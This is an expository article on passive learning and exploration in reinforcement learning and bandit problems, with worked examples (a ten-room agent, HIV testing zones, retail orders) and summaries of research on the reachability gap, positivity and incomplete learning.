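# Passive learning and deliberate exploration: when greedy, random and posterior-sampling policies never learn about states they do not visit

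## What are passive learning and the reachability gap?

In a sequential decision problem, a person or program chooses an action, sees the result, and then chooses again. Passive learning means learning only from the results of actions the learner would have taken anyway, and never choosing an action in order to find something out. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes exploration, by contrast, as taking suboptimal actions to gather information that will allow better actions later. A passive learner that wrongly thinks an action is bad will avoid it, and so will never collect the results that would correct the mistake.

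In *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a planner who decides where in a city to send a mobile HIV-testing service. The planner ranks zones by how much undetected infection each one probably has. A low-ranked zone may have little infection, or it may never have been tested, in which case its rank is only a guess. The ranking doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a planner who always sends the service to the top zone will not run the tests that would.

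### States, actions and policies

A state is the situation in which a choice has to be made, such as the stock on a shop's shelves or a robot's position in a room. An action is one of the options open in that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. The deployed policy is the one in use, and it matters most here because it generates the data.

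A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model that combines these. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and two tables. One table gives the average reward for taking action a in state x, and the other gives the probability of each state coming next. "Markov" means that both tables depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. Many problems also divide into episodes, which are runs that end and then restart from the beginning, like games of chess. The value of a policy, written V, is its average total reward per episode.

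A program that learns from rewards gets evidence about one state-action pair at a time, meaning one action taken in one state. It learns how good its chosen action was but not whether another would have been better, whereas a program trained on labeled photographs is given the right label whatever it guesses. Visitation is how often a policy reaches a given state or state-action pair, and for many pairs it is zero.

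In *Bayesian adaptive algorithms for locating HIV mobile testing services*, Gonsalves, Copple and colleagues (2018) simulated a city of 36 zones in which a search strategy picked one zone a day for 180 days and ran 25 tests there. Each strategy saw only the results of its own tests. If we ignore the slow changes in each zone's population, the problem has a single state and 36 actions, which makes 36 state-action pairs, and a planner who goes to the same zone every day visits only one of them.

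### Priors, posteriors and regret

In this literature, a belief is a probability distribution over what an action might yield. The prior is the belief before new evidence, and the posterior is the belief after it. Gonsalves and colleagues describe the belief about each zone with a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), where α and β act like running counts of positive and negative tests. Its mean is α/(α + β). If x of m new tests are positive, the posterior is Beta(α + x, β + m − x).

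Suppose an old survey leaves a planner with a belief of Beta(2, 98) for a harbour zone, an average of 2%, and Beta(1, 99) for a hillside zone, an average of 1%. The planner tests only at the harbour. After 40 days and 1,000 tests with 20 positives, the harbour belief is Beta(22, 1078), which still averages 2% but is much more certain. The hillside belief is still Beta(1, 99). If the true hillside rate is 3%, the planner is missing about a quarter of a case per day (25 tests times one percentage point), and more testing at the harbour will only make the harbour estimate more precise.

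This planner follows a posterior-mean policy. It averages over its current beliefs and picks the action that would be best if that average were true. The policy is greedy because it ignores what the planner might learn from an action.

A planner neglects an untested zone only if it starts with a low estimate for that zone. Gonsalves and colleagues start every zone at Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of one half, although no zone in their city has more than 3% undetected infection. Under that prior, an untested zone looks so promising that even a greedy planner would test there. The survey planner neglects the hillside because the survey made it look less promising than the harbour.

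The other is that the two beliefs are separate. Gonsalves and colleagues also tried a model that links the zones through a shared city-wide infection level and an assumption that neighbouring zones resemble each other. Under that model, a test at the harbour does shift the estimate for the hillside. But this shift is an inference from the assumed resemblance, so the estimate could still be wrong if the hillside is unlike its neighbours.

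Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with a benchmark, usually the best policy it could have followed throughout. Measured against "always test on the hillside", the survey planner's expected regret grows by a quarter of a case each day, reaching 45 cases after 180 days. Regret levels off when a learner is approaching the best policy, so how it grows over time matters more than its value on any given day.

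### Learning passively and exploring

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer example of passive learning. (This is the group's HIV-testing paper of May 2026, rewritten and retitled by October.) A retailer fits a simulator, a model of customer demand, to past sales and uses it to compute each store's orders. When demand rises, a store that keeps to its old orders sells out. The retailer learns that everything on the shelves sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold as well.

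The retailer might now leave the simulator unchanged or refit it regularly to new sales. Parikh and colleagues call regular refitting passive adaptation. It uses only on-policy data, meaning the outcomes of actions that the deployed policy itself chose. Refitting is often the responsible choice, but it provides no evidence about the larger order, because the policy never places that order.

There are broadly two ways to get such evidence. Undirected exploration adds randomness to the choice of action without regard to what is unknown. An epsilon-greedy policy usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability epsilon, picks any action at random. A softmax policy gives every action some chance and better-looking actions a larger one. A number called the temperature controls how even the chances are, and a high temperature makes them nearly equal. Under either policy, the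 learner may randomly choose actions it already understands well. Thrun and Moller make this criticism in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, where they write that random exploration "happens by chance and is thus undirected".

Directed exploration chooses actions because they lead to states or state-action pairs the learner knows little about. Thrun and Moller list several signs of ignorance it can use: few past visits, no recent visit, or large errors in past predictions. Another widely used method ranks actions by an upper confidence bound (UCB), the estimated value plus a bonus that grows with uncertainty.

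Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, does not fit neatly into either category. In the testing problem, it draws one infection rate at random from the current belief about each zone and goes to the zone with the highest draw. The draws vary most for the zones the planner knows least about, so unlike in epsilon-greedy, the randomness depends on the planner's uncertainty.

Thrun and Moller compared pure exploitation, random choice and directed exploration on a simulated robot that could reach its goal by two equally good paths around an obstacle. The robot that acted at random crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the controller trained this way found no path to the goal. The robot that pursued the goal, with a little randomness at the start, crashed 11,000 times in 15,000 runs and found one of the two paths. Its model of the room was accurate only along that path. The directed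 robot used a second neural network to estimate its model's likely error in each region, and it headed for the regions with large expected errors, except where a collision looked likely. It found both paths and crashed 4,000 times in 15,000 runs.

The result favours directed exploration, but the path that the goal-seeking robot missed was no better than the one it found. A learner can be wrong about most of the world and still act optimally if that part of the world offers nothing better. We should therefore measure the harm from passive learning by the value lost rather than the number of wrong beliefs. Thrun and Moller also concede that their method tries to cover more or less the whole space of states and actions, which is hopeless when the space is large.

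### The local gap and the reachability gap

In the May version of the retailers' paper, Parikh and colleagues divide the value gap, the difference between what the best policy and the deployed policy earn, into a local part and a reachability part. They separate the two parts by whether the deployed policy visits the states involved.

It is better to define "unvisited" by state-action pairs than by states. The shop that sells out is in a familiar state every day, but it has never placed a larger order. If we counted only states, nothing would be unvisited, and ordinary sales data would seem able to correct the loss from ordering too little. The October version also uses pairs, which it calls "cells".

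Carried over to pairs, the idea needs three policies:

- d is the deployed policy, which is greedy under the current beliefs.
- b is the best policy there is.
- c is the policy that the learner would choose if the data from d had corrected its beliefs about every pair that d visits, with all its other beliefs left alone.

The value gap then splits as follows:

V(b) − V(d) = (V(c) − V(d)) + (V(b) − V(c))

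The equation holds for any c because V(c) cancels, so the meaning of the two terms depends on how c is defined. The local gap, V(c) − V(d), is the value lost through errors that the deployed policy's own data can correct. A passive learner recovers it by continuing to update. The reachability gap, V(b) − V(c), is the value that the learner cannot recover until it visits pairs that d does not visit.

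For the survey planner, the local gap is zero. Its belief that the harbour has a rate of 2% is already correct, so there is nothing to correct and c is the same policy as d. The whole quarter of a case per day is therefore reachability gap.

The split can change from one round to the next. Policy c may take actions that d never took. Once the learner deploys c, it gets data on those actions, and the two gaps have to be recalculated. The local gap can be negative for a while, because a learner that discovers it has overrated the action it prefers may switch to one it has overrated even more, and do worse until it gets data on the new action. The process stops when the learner is right about the visited pairs and would still choose its current policy. From then on c and d are the same, the local gap is zero, and any remaining loss is reachability gap, which more data from the same policy will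 not shrink.

### The ten-room example

A small artificial problem isolates the reachability gap. An agent stands at the entrance to a row of ten rooms. It makes up to ten decisions, each time choosing to leave or to step forward into the next room. Leaving gives a reward of 0.6 from any position and ends the episode. Each step forward subtracts 0.01 from the total reward. The first nine rooms are empty. The last room gives a reward of 1.0 and also ends the episode, but the agent believes that its reward is 0.5.

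Everything else the agent believes is true. It knows what leaving pays and what a step costs, and it is wrong about a single number. Its options look like this:

| Plan | What the agent expects to earn | What it would really earn |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at the entrance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Enter one room, then leave | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Enter nine rooms, then leave | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Walk to the last room | 0.40 | 0.90 |

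The greedy policy leaves at once and earns 0.60. The best policy walks all the way, incurs a total penalty of 0.10 over ten steps, and collects 1.0, for a net reward of 0.90. The greedy policy therefore earns 0.30 less than the best policy in every episode.

The problem has ten states with two actions each, so there are 20 state-action pairs. The greedy policy leaves at the entrance and visits only one pair. The best policy steps forward each time and visits ten, none of which the greedy policy visits. After each episode, the greedy agent records a reward of 0.6 for leaving, which matches what it already believed, so it would get the same reward if it never updated its beliefs. Its beliefs about the visited pair are correct, so the local gap is zero and the reachability gap is the full 0.30.

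Underrating the last room keeps the greedy agent away from the evidence that would correct its estimate, but overrating the room leads the agent to that evidence. Suppose the room's reward were 0.5 and the agent believed it was 0.8. The greedy policy would walk to the end, expecting to earn 0.70, and would earn 0.40. After seeing the room, the agent would correct its estimate, leave at the entrance from then on, and earn 0.60, which is the most any policy can earn in this version. The loss of 0.20 would be all local gap, and ordinary updating would close it.

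Some underestimates are also harmless, as with the robot's second path. The walk reduces the agent's reward by 0.10 and leaving gives 0.6, so the trip to the last room is worthwhile only if the reward there is more than 0.70. If the true reward were 0.65, the agent would never correct its belief of 0.5, but it would lose no reward as a result.

The agent does not check the last room because it estimates that walking there earns 0.40 and leaving earns 0.60, so the trip appears to lose 0.20. In fact, each trip would gain 0.30, including the first. A posterior-mean policy's calculation has no term for the possibility that the estimate of 0.5 is wrong, however unsure of it the agent is. Walking only part of the way does not help, because the first nine rooms give no information about the tenth.

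Measured against the best policy, the greedy agent's regret is 30 after a hundred episodes and 300 after a thousand. It grows linearly because nothing in the building changes, but regret can also grow faster. In the October version, Parikh and colleagues analyse an action that the deployed policy never takes and whose payoff keeps drifting away from the simulator's figure. The loss in each period then grows, and over a long enough horizon the regret grows with the square of the number of periods, whether or not the operator refits the simulator to its own data.

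## What can the deployed policy's own data never show?

In the ten-room example, the greedy agent would record the same 0.6 per episode whether the reward in the last room was 0 or 100, so no analysis of the record can reveal the one number the agent has wrong. A short proof establishes this for every learner and every method of analysis.

### Two worlds with the same record

Take two worlds that are identical except at state-action pairs the learner never visits. In the ten-room example, the last room pays 0.5 in world A and 1.0 in world B, and the learner starts with the same beliefs in both. The proof follows the learner one choice at a time:

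1. Before its first choice, the learner has the same information in both worlds. It therefore takes the same action, or draws its action from the same probabilities.
2. The action leads to a pair where the two worlds agree, so the reward and the next state have the same probabilities in both.
3. The record so far therefore has the same distribution in both worlds. The learner picks its next action from that record, so the next action has the same distribution too, and step 2 applies again.
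4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers a record of any length.

An analysis uses only the record, perhaps with some added randomness, so its results also have the same distribution in both worlds. Suppose an engineer builds an alarm to go off when the last room is worth the walk, and tunes it to go off by mistake in 5% of runs in world A. It will go off in 5% of runs in world B as well. Parikh and colleagues prove more generally that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any such detector add up to at least one, so no such detector does better than flipping a weighted coin.

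The learner may update by any rule and choose at random, as long as it has no chance of reaching the pairs where the worlds differ. At the pairs it does visit, the worlds must agree in full, not only on average. A shop might earn 5 a day on average in both worlds, while a hidden seasonal factor makes good days come in runs in only one of them. An analyst who studies the order of the days can then tell the two worlds apart.

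The proof is only about the record. The agent could still ask someone who has been in the last room.

### Positivity

Epidemiologists have the same problem when their data come from other people's decisions. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) uses the invented example of a prenatal programme that might reduce newborn deaths. Only tertiary hospitals, which provide specialist care, have adopted the programme. In these hospitals, mortality is 2.3 per 1,000 births with or without it. In the other hospitals, mortality is 2.9 without the programme and is listed as "NA" with it.

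If an analyst overlooked the empty entry and fitted a regression that adjusts for hospital type, the estimated effect of zero would come entirely from the tertiary hospitals. The analyst would conclude that the programme works nowhere, but the estimate is correct for the other hospitals only if the programme has the same effect there.

The condition that fails here is positivity. For a treatment A and groups l, Labrecque writes it as

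0 < Pr(A = 1 | L = l) < 1 for every group l,

so every group must have some chance of treatment and some chance of no treatment. If we read "group" as state and "treatment" as action, this becomes a condition on the policy, which must give every action some chance in every state. Where decisions follow one another, the policy must also reach the state in the first place. A greedy policy without ties violates positivity by construction, because it gives one action in each state probability one and every other action probability zero.

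Labrecque distinguishes two reasons an entry can be empty. Only tertiary hospitals may have the infrastructure to run the programme, or the data may include so few other hospitals that, by chance, none of them ran it. *Positivity* (2022) calls a gap that holds throughout the population a problem of identifiability, and a chance gap in one sample a problem of estimability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data collected in the same way would determine it. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) points out that when a gap is due to chance, an analyst with infinite data could still estimate the effect. If a combination never appears at all, the analyst's model has to extrapolate.

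The gap in the greedy agent's data is permanent if the agent keeps acting the same way. Unlike a hospital researcher, who usually has to accept the gaps in a data set, the agent creates its own gap and could close it by walking to the last room.

### Never visited and rarely visited

If a policy visits a pair with probability p per episode, then n visits take about n/p episodes. How many visits the learner needs depends on how firmly it holds its mistaken belief. In the simulations by Parikh and colleagues, the simulator's original figure counts for as much as 25 observations. After N visits, the estimate is

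(25 × original figure + sum of the N outcomes) / (25 + N).

Suppose the ten-room agent holds its belief of 0.5 with this weight, and something other than its greedy choice occasionally takes it to the last room. The agent will start choosing to go there once its estimate exceeds 0.70. Each visit gives a reward of 1.0, so this happens after the 17th visit, when the estimate is (12.5 + 17)/42, or about 0.702.

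| Chance of a visit per episode | Average wait for one visit | Average wait for 17 visits | Chance of no visit in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 episodes | 1,700 episodes | practically zero |
| 0.000001 | 1 million episodes | 17 million episodes | 99% |
| 0 | never happens | never happens | 100% |

At one episode a minute, 1,700 episodes take a little over a day and 17 million take 32 years. A probability of one in a million isn't unusual, since ten choices in a row that each have a one-in-four chance have a combined probability of about that.

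By the definitions of the two gaps, any p above zero moves the loss from the reachability gap to the local gap, because the policy's own data will eventually correct the error. For p = 0.000001, this eventual correction is of almost no practical use. *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong positivity. Weak positivity requires every probability to be above zero and, together with the other standard causal assumptions, is enough for identification. Strong positivity requires every probability to be above some fixed floor and allows efficient estimates. A learner that visits a pair once in a million episodes has, in practice, only weak positivity.

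### When past results steer the choices

A learner must visit a pair to learn its mean outcome, but the plain average of the outcomes it saw there can still be wrong. Parikh and colleagues work out when this happens. If the operator fixed the policy in advance, the average outcome at a visited pair is an unbiased estimate of that pair's true mean. If no unit ever visits the pair, the data don't identify its mean. The analysis is more complicated when the policy reacts to past results, as every learner's does.

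Imagine many shops that look alike to a retailer. In half of them, hidden demand is high and a larger order would earn 10. In the other half, demand is low and the same order would earn 4. The true mean is 7. The retailer tries the larger order with probability 0.8 in shops with good past sales and 0.2 in the rest, and past sales happen to track the hidden demand perfectly. Most of the trials then take place in the better shops, and the average outcome is

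(0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 4) / 0.5 = 8.8.

If the usual order earned 8 on average, the retailer would switch every shop to the larger one and lose 1 per shop.

In general, the bias is Cov(P, M)/E[P], where P is the probability of taking the action given the history, M is the expected payoff given the history, and E[P] is the average of P. Cov(P, M) is the covariance of P and M, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 0.9 and the average of P is 0.5, so the bias is 1.8. The bias disappears when P and M are uncorrelated, as they are when the retailer picks shops by lottery.

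The retailer can also remove the bias by dividing each outcome by the probability of the choice that produced it. A trial with probability 0.2 then counts five times, and one with probability 0.8 counts 1.25 times. The average over all the shops, counting zero for each shop that kept its usual order, is 7. But this works only if P is above zero for every history. If shops with poor sales never place the larger order, the plain average is 10, and no reweighting can recover the missing 4s. Under a deterministic greedy policy, P is always either zero or one, so the correction can't recover the outcomes for any history where the policy doesn't place the larger order.

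### Lock-in and hidden drift

Whether the estimate for an untried action changes depends on the model. In the main theorems of Parikh and colleagues, the learner holds a separate prior for each state-action pair and updates it only from observations of that pair, so the estimate for an unvisited pair stays at its original value. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in and stress that it is a property of the fitted model rather than of the data.

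A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate will ignore an action forever if some other action starts with a higher estimate and every reward it then yields is also above the ignored action's estimate. Leaving the building meets this condition because its estimate starts at 0.60 and it yields 0.60 every time, while the estimate for the walk stays at 0.40. When rewards are noisy, a run of low rewards from the preferred action can make the learner switch, so which learners get stuck depends partly on chance.

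Lock-in does more damage if the neglected action is improving. Parikh and colleagues construct a case with one state and two actions. The usual action always has the same payoff. The other action's payoff starts lower but rises by D in every period in which the operator takes the usual one, much as a field recovers while the farmer plants another. If the operator switches, the payoff stops rising. After T0 periods the two payoffs are equal, and from then on the other action has the higher payoff. But the usual action's payoff hasn't changed, so an operator who keeps taking it sees no change in the data, even when refitting the model every day.

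To measure the loss, we compare this operator with one who switches at the best possible moment. Periods run from 0 to T. Someone who switches at period s gains D(s − T0) in every remaining period, and there are T + 1 − s of these. Switching early leaves more periods but a smaller gain in each, and the product is largest about halfway between T0 and the end. The regret is therefore at least

D((T + 1 − T0)/2)² − D/4,

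where the last term allows for the switch having to fall on a whole period.

If D = 0.01 and T0 = 100, the neglected action starts 1.0 behind. For T = 1,000, the best moment to switch is period 550, when that action is 4.5 ahead and 451 periods remain. The loss is 451 × 4.5, or about 2,030. For T = 2,000, the best moment is period 1,050, when the action is 9.5 ahead and 951 periods remain, so the loss is about 9,030. Doubling T therefore multiplies the loss by about 4.5. The loss can't grow much faster than this, because another of the paper's bounds caps it at 2D(T + 1)² in this example, which is about 20,000 for T = 1,000.

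The benchmark operator knows in advance when to switch, which no learner does, so an operator who explored sensibly would recover only part of the 2,030. The figures also depend on the payoff rising for the whole period. If demand for larger orders rose for a year and then levelled off, the loss would go back to growing in proportion to time. In either case, only a trial of the neglected action can reveal the change, and a trial reduces reward if nothing has changed.

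### When shared structure reveals an untried action

A retailer doesn't have to use separate priors and often knows enough to do better. Suppose demand is either low or high, and the retailer knows what each order earns in each case but not how often demand is now high. When the retailer last checked, demand was high 20% of the time. It is now high 60% of the time.

| | Low demand | High demand | Average at 20% high | Average at 60% high |
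|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Larger order | 1 | 11 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

The shops place only the usual order, and the retailer sees that order's average earnings rise from 4.4 to 5.2. If h is the share of high demand, the usual order earns 4 + 2h on average, so h must now be 0.6. The larger order must then earn 1 + 10h = 7.0 on average, so the retailer can switch to it without having tried it.

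Suppose instead that the usual order is so small that it sells out whether demand is low or high, so it earns 5 for every value of h. The larger order's average earnings could be anywhere from 1 to 11, depending on h, and the sales data don't narrow this range. A retailer who keeps assuming that h is 20% estimates that the larger order would earn 3.0 on average, stays with the usual one, and earns 2.0 less per period than the larger order would on average.

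Parikh and colleagues give a general test for K possible demand conditions, which they call regimes. The test uses a table with one row for each visited pair, listing its known payoff in each regime, and a row of ones because the shares sum to one. The visited pairs determine the shares, whatever the shares are, exactly when the table has K independent rows (rank K). In the working example, the rows are (4, 6) and (1, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the condition holds. In the sold-out case, the rows are (5, 5) and (1, 1). The first is five times the second, so the rank is 1 and the condition fails.

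With three regimes, the data can be enough to predict the payoffs of some untried orders but not others. Suppose the usual order earns 2 when demand is low and 5 when it is medium or high, because it sells out in both cases. The rows (2, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 1) have rank 2, one short of the 3 needed to identify how common each regime is. The retailer can work out how common low demand is, but not how the rest divides between medium and high. It can still predict the payoff of any untried order that earns the same under medium and high demand. To predict the payoff of an order that earns more under high demand than medium, it would need another visited pair, such as one with payoffs of 3, 6 and 8, which would bring the rank to 3.

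A failed rank condition doesn't always lead to worse decisions, because the retailer needs to know the shares of each demand regime only well enough to choose the right action. In one of the vending-machine simulations by Parikh and colleagues, demand had three regimes and the visited pairs gave a rank of only 2. The true shares were 5% low, 25% medium and 70% high. Among the shares consistent with the data, the method selected those closest to its old calibration, about 3%, 32% and 65%. These were wrong, but they led to the same orders as the true shares in all 20 stock states.

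The two-worlds argument still holds, because two worlds that differ only in what the larger order earns produce the same record. The retailer can tell them apart only because it assumes it knows what the larger order earns in each regime, which rules one of them out in advance. That knowledge has to come from somewhere else, such as old experiments, and it can go out of date. If a new product has made larger orders more profitable, the retailer may never find out.

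Medical statisticians also use assumptions in place of missing data. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) considers groups of patients in which a treatment has probability zero. It shows that analysts can sometimes still identify the treatment's effect by assuming that certain causal pathways are absent in those groups. But they would have to find every such group, which is hard when patients differ in many respects.

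A weaker assumption is that similar actions have similar payoffs, so a result for one order limits what a slightly larger order could earn. This assumption fails where payoffs jump, as they do at the last of the ten rooms. Gonsalves and colleagues rely on a similar assumption for their linked zones.

### Neural networks trained on another agent's data

A neural network also links its estimates for different pairs, but nobody writes the links down or checks them. All the estimates depend on the same weights, so training on one pair shifts the estimates for others. An untried action's estimate therefore no longer stays fixed, but it changes without any evidence about that action.

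In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney measured how much harm this can do. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. Each agent used a network that estimates the value of each possible action, and the two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. The active agent played the game and trained on its own experience. The passive agent trained on the same batches of that experience in the same order, and played only during tests.

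"Passive" has a narrower meaning here than in the retailer's case. The retailer learns from the results of its own policy, but the passive agent learns from the results of someone else's, so it can't even correct an overestimate by acting on it.

The passive agents generally did much worse than their active partners, even though the partners had learned from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their estimates tended to agree for the actions the active agent usually took and to differ for the others, for which there was little data.

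A second experiment removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one agent, copied it, and let the original keep playing without learning. The copy then trained on the original's games. Although the copy started as a strong player with the same policy that generated its data, its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues looked for the cause of the passive agent's lower score. Learning from its own predictions of future reward can magnify an agent's errors, but most of the difference remained when the passive agent learned from its partner's predictions instead. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. The passive agent came closer to its partner's score when the active agent took random actions more often, which widened the data's coverage. Having the game randomly repeat the previous action, whatever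 the agent chose, made no substantial difference. Enlarging the store of past experience up to fourfold mostly delayed the decline.

On small control problems, the gap between the two agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of its partner's network and trained only its own last layer, it played about as well as its partner. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main problem is having little data on some actions combined with a network flexible enough to extrapolate wrongly about them. The evidence comes from one family of game-playing agents, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

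In another experiment, the passive agent also played and trained partly on its own games. When these made up 10% to 20% of its training data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. This fits the idea that an agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them. However, the agents also took occasional random actions, so the experiment can't separate what they learned by following their own mistaken preferences from what they learned from those random actions.

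## When does a greedy policy get stuck, and when does it learn anyway?

The ten-room agent starts with a wrong belief, but a greedy learner can also form one from its own first results. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.4. The learner tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A fails and B succeeds, so A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B will often fail after that, but its one success keeps its average above 0, so the learner never returns to A.

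The full risk is higher than 0.16 because the learner can also settle on B after both first trials fail, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it breaks ties with a fair coin, it then chooses at random until one action succeeds and keeps that action forever, because the other's average is still 0. B gets the first success 40% of the time, which adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. The learner therefore settles on B permanently in at least 25.6% of runs. Choosing B yields 0.2 fewer successes per round on average, so expected regret grows by at least 0.05 per round.

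Many of the learners that end up with A have also learned little about B. With probability 0.36, A succeeds and B fails at the start, and the learner never tries B again.

### Incomplete learning

Economists and control engineers call it incomplete learning when a learner has some chance of taking the best action only finitely often over an unlimited number of rounds. Michael Rothschild described an early case in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). A shopkeeper can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at either. The shopkeeper considers what can be learned from each sale, so the policy isn't greedy. But the shopkeeper also values money now above money later, so eventually testing the worse-looking price again isn't worth the cost. There is a positive probability that the shopkeeper has settled on the wrong price by then.

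In *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (1982), Lai and Robbins considered an operator who adjusts an input to bring an output to a target, without knowing how strongly the output responds. After each round, the operator refits a line to all the data and chooses the input that would hit the target if the line were exact. With positive probability, the input settles at a wrong value.

In *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* (2018), Keskin and Zeevi attribute such failures to uninformative points. If a heater's output is its setting times an unknown factor, a setting of zero gives the same reading whatever the factor is. An operator whose estimate leads to that setting therefore learns nothing more. Keskin and Zeevi also found that the operator may escape if the factor drifts away from the uninformative point fast enough.

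*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the work on control problems proved only that the probability of failure is above zero, and only for learners with one or two initial observations. That work left open whether a little more data would solve the problem.

### More trials before turning greedy

If the learner tries each action ten times before acting greedily, A fails all ten times with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. But A can look worse than B even if some of its tries succeed.

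| Trials of each action | Chance that A trails B (0.6 against 0.4) | Chance that A trails B (0.52 against 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 23% |
| 10 | 13% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 26% |

A learner that starts with A behind isn't necessarily stuck, because B's average may later fall below A's. Banihashem and colleagues work out how often it never does. Their learners are customers who arrive one after another on a shopping platform, read all the earlier reviews, and buy whichever of two products looks better. No customer experiments for the benefit of later ones, so together they act like one greedy learner. If the platform starts with n reviews of each product and the success rates differ by Δ, the probability that no customer ever buys the better product is at least

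(C₁/√n) · e^(−C₂nΔ²),

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants that depend on how far the success rates stay from 0 and 1.

The proof combines two unlucky events. First, the better product's first n reviews must average slightly less than the worse product's true rate. This is quite likely when Δ is small, because an average of n reviews is typically off by about 1/√n. Second, the worse product's average must never fall more than about 1/√n below its own true rate, however many customers buy it. The probability of this is at least a constant times 1/√n. The two events involve different products' reviews, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

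When Δ is below about 1/√n, the exponential factor hardly matters, and a hundred times as many initial reviews lowers the bound only tenfold. When Δ is larger, the bound falls very fast as initial reviews are added. More early data therefore protects well against large mistakes but poorly against small ones, though a small mistake loses little per round. The paper doesn't give values for the constants, so we can work out how the risk scales but not how large it is.

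This lower bound on the probability of failure also holds, up to constants, for customers who mark down a product because it has few reviews, even if some are far more cautious than others.

With more than two products, the result depends on how many are good. If one product is best and the others are all worse by the same amount, each added product gives customers another way to settle on a worse one, and the bound rises with the number of worse products, up to one half. If only one product is bad, customers get stuck on it only when every good product has a poor start, and the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of good products grows.

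### Beliefs in place of averages

After one failure on A in the unlucky start, a Bayesian learner with uniform priors estimates A's success rate at 1/3, rather than zero, and B's at 2/3. B's estimate then drifts towards its true rate of 0.4, which is still above 1/3. This is a standard random-walk problem, and in about 44% of runs B's estimate never falls to 1/3 along the way. The prior therefore makes it less certain that a greedy policy will never try A again, but it can still happen.

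Banihashem and colleagues prove a more general result for a learner whose prior is correct, in the sense that nature draws the true success rates from it. If the learner initially expects A to be better than B by Δ, then with probability at least Δ it never tries B. The proof is short:

1. Let Z be the expected advantage of A over B, given the data so far. At the start, Z = Δ.
2. A Bayesian learner can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, so the average of Z over all possible futures stays at Δ. This remains true if we stop each future at the moment the learner first tries B.
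3. The learner tries B only when Z has fallen to zero or below. The futures in which it tries B therefore contribute nothing positive to the average.
4. The rest must supply the whole of Δ. Since Z never exceeds 1, they must have a total probability of at least Δ.

The result holds even if the learner's beliefs about A and B are linked, so that trials of A also shift the estimate for B.

The probability that the learner never tries B can be much higher than Δ. Suppose the prior is Beta(3, 2) for A (mean 0.6) and Beta(1, 1) for B (mean 0.5). The learner switches to B as soon as A's observed failures outnumber its successes, because A's estimate then falls to 0.5. If A's true rate p is above one half, the chance that the learner never switches is (2p − 1)/p, or about 57% for p = 0.7. Averaged over the prior for A, the learner never tries B in 37.5% of runs, while the theorem guarantees only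 10%.

Most of these runs do no harm, because A is better. But in 8.75% of all runs, the learner never tries B even though B is better. This loses an average of 0.0125 per round across all runs. The learner's prior and reasoning are correct, and it loses reward only because it ignores the information a trial of B could provide. Banihashem and colleagues show that regret grows linearly whenever the two actions have different prior means and the prior density stays above some positive minimum for every combination of success rates.

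### Exploring for a few rounds

Real customers often make several choices in a row. Someone using an AI system to write a CV may try a few prompts, including an unpromising one early on because it could help with the next attempt. If many users each explore a little and share their results, we might expect their exploration to accumulate.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) show in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that a greedy policy often fails to learn. In their model, each customer makes m choices between two actions, sees everyone's earlier results, and follows the best possible plan for those m rounds. Each try has a small cost, and the customer may skip rounds. For every fixed m, there is a positive probability that the customers choose the better action only a limited number of times, and with small enough costs their expected regret grows linearly. This holds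 whether customers care about the total of their m results, the best of them, or the worst.

Suppose each customer makes three choices and everyone starts with a uniform belief about B. After three failures, the belief is Beta(1, 4). If a new customer tried B twice and succeeded both times, the estimate would rise to 3/7, or about 0.43. If A's estimate stays above one half, B would still look worse than A, so the customer has no reason to try it. But a B with a true success rate of 70% fails three times in a row with probability 2.7%, and A's true success rate may well be lower than 70%.

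Longer visits require a longer run of bad luck. If the initial belief about B is Beta(α, β), then 1 + (m − 1)β/α failures, with the fraction rounded down, are enough for this argument. The proved lower bound on the probability of failure falls exponentially with m, but Banihashem and colleagues leave open how the true probability changes.

They also describe an exception, in which customers can't skip rounds and care only about their best result, and each result is either a success or a failure. Once a customer has succeeded, the remaining choices make no difference, so the customer picks at random and so keeps testing both actions.

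### Self-identifiability

So far, the learner has known little or nothing about how its actions are related. But the retailer who knew what each order earned under high and low demand could switch to a larger order without trying it first. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy learner from getting stuck.

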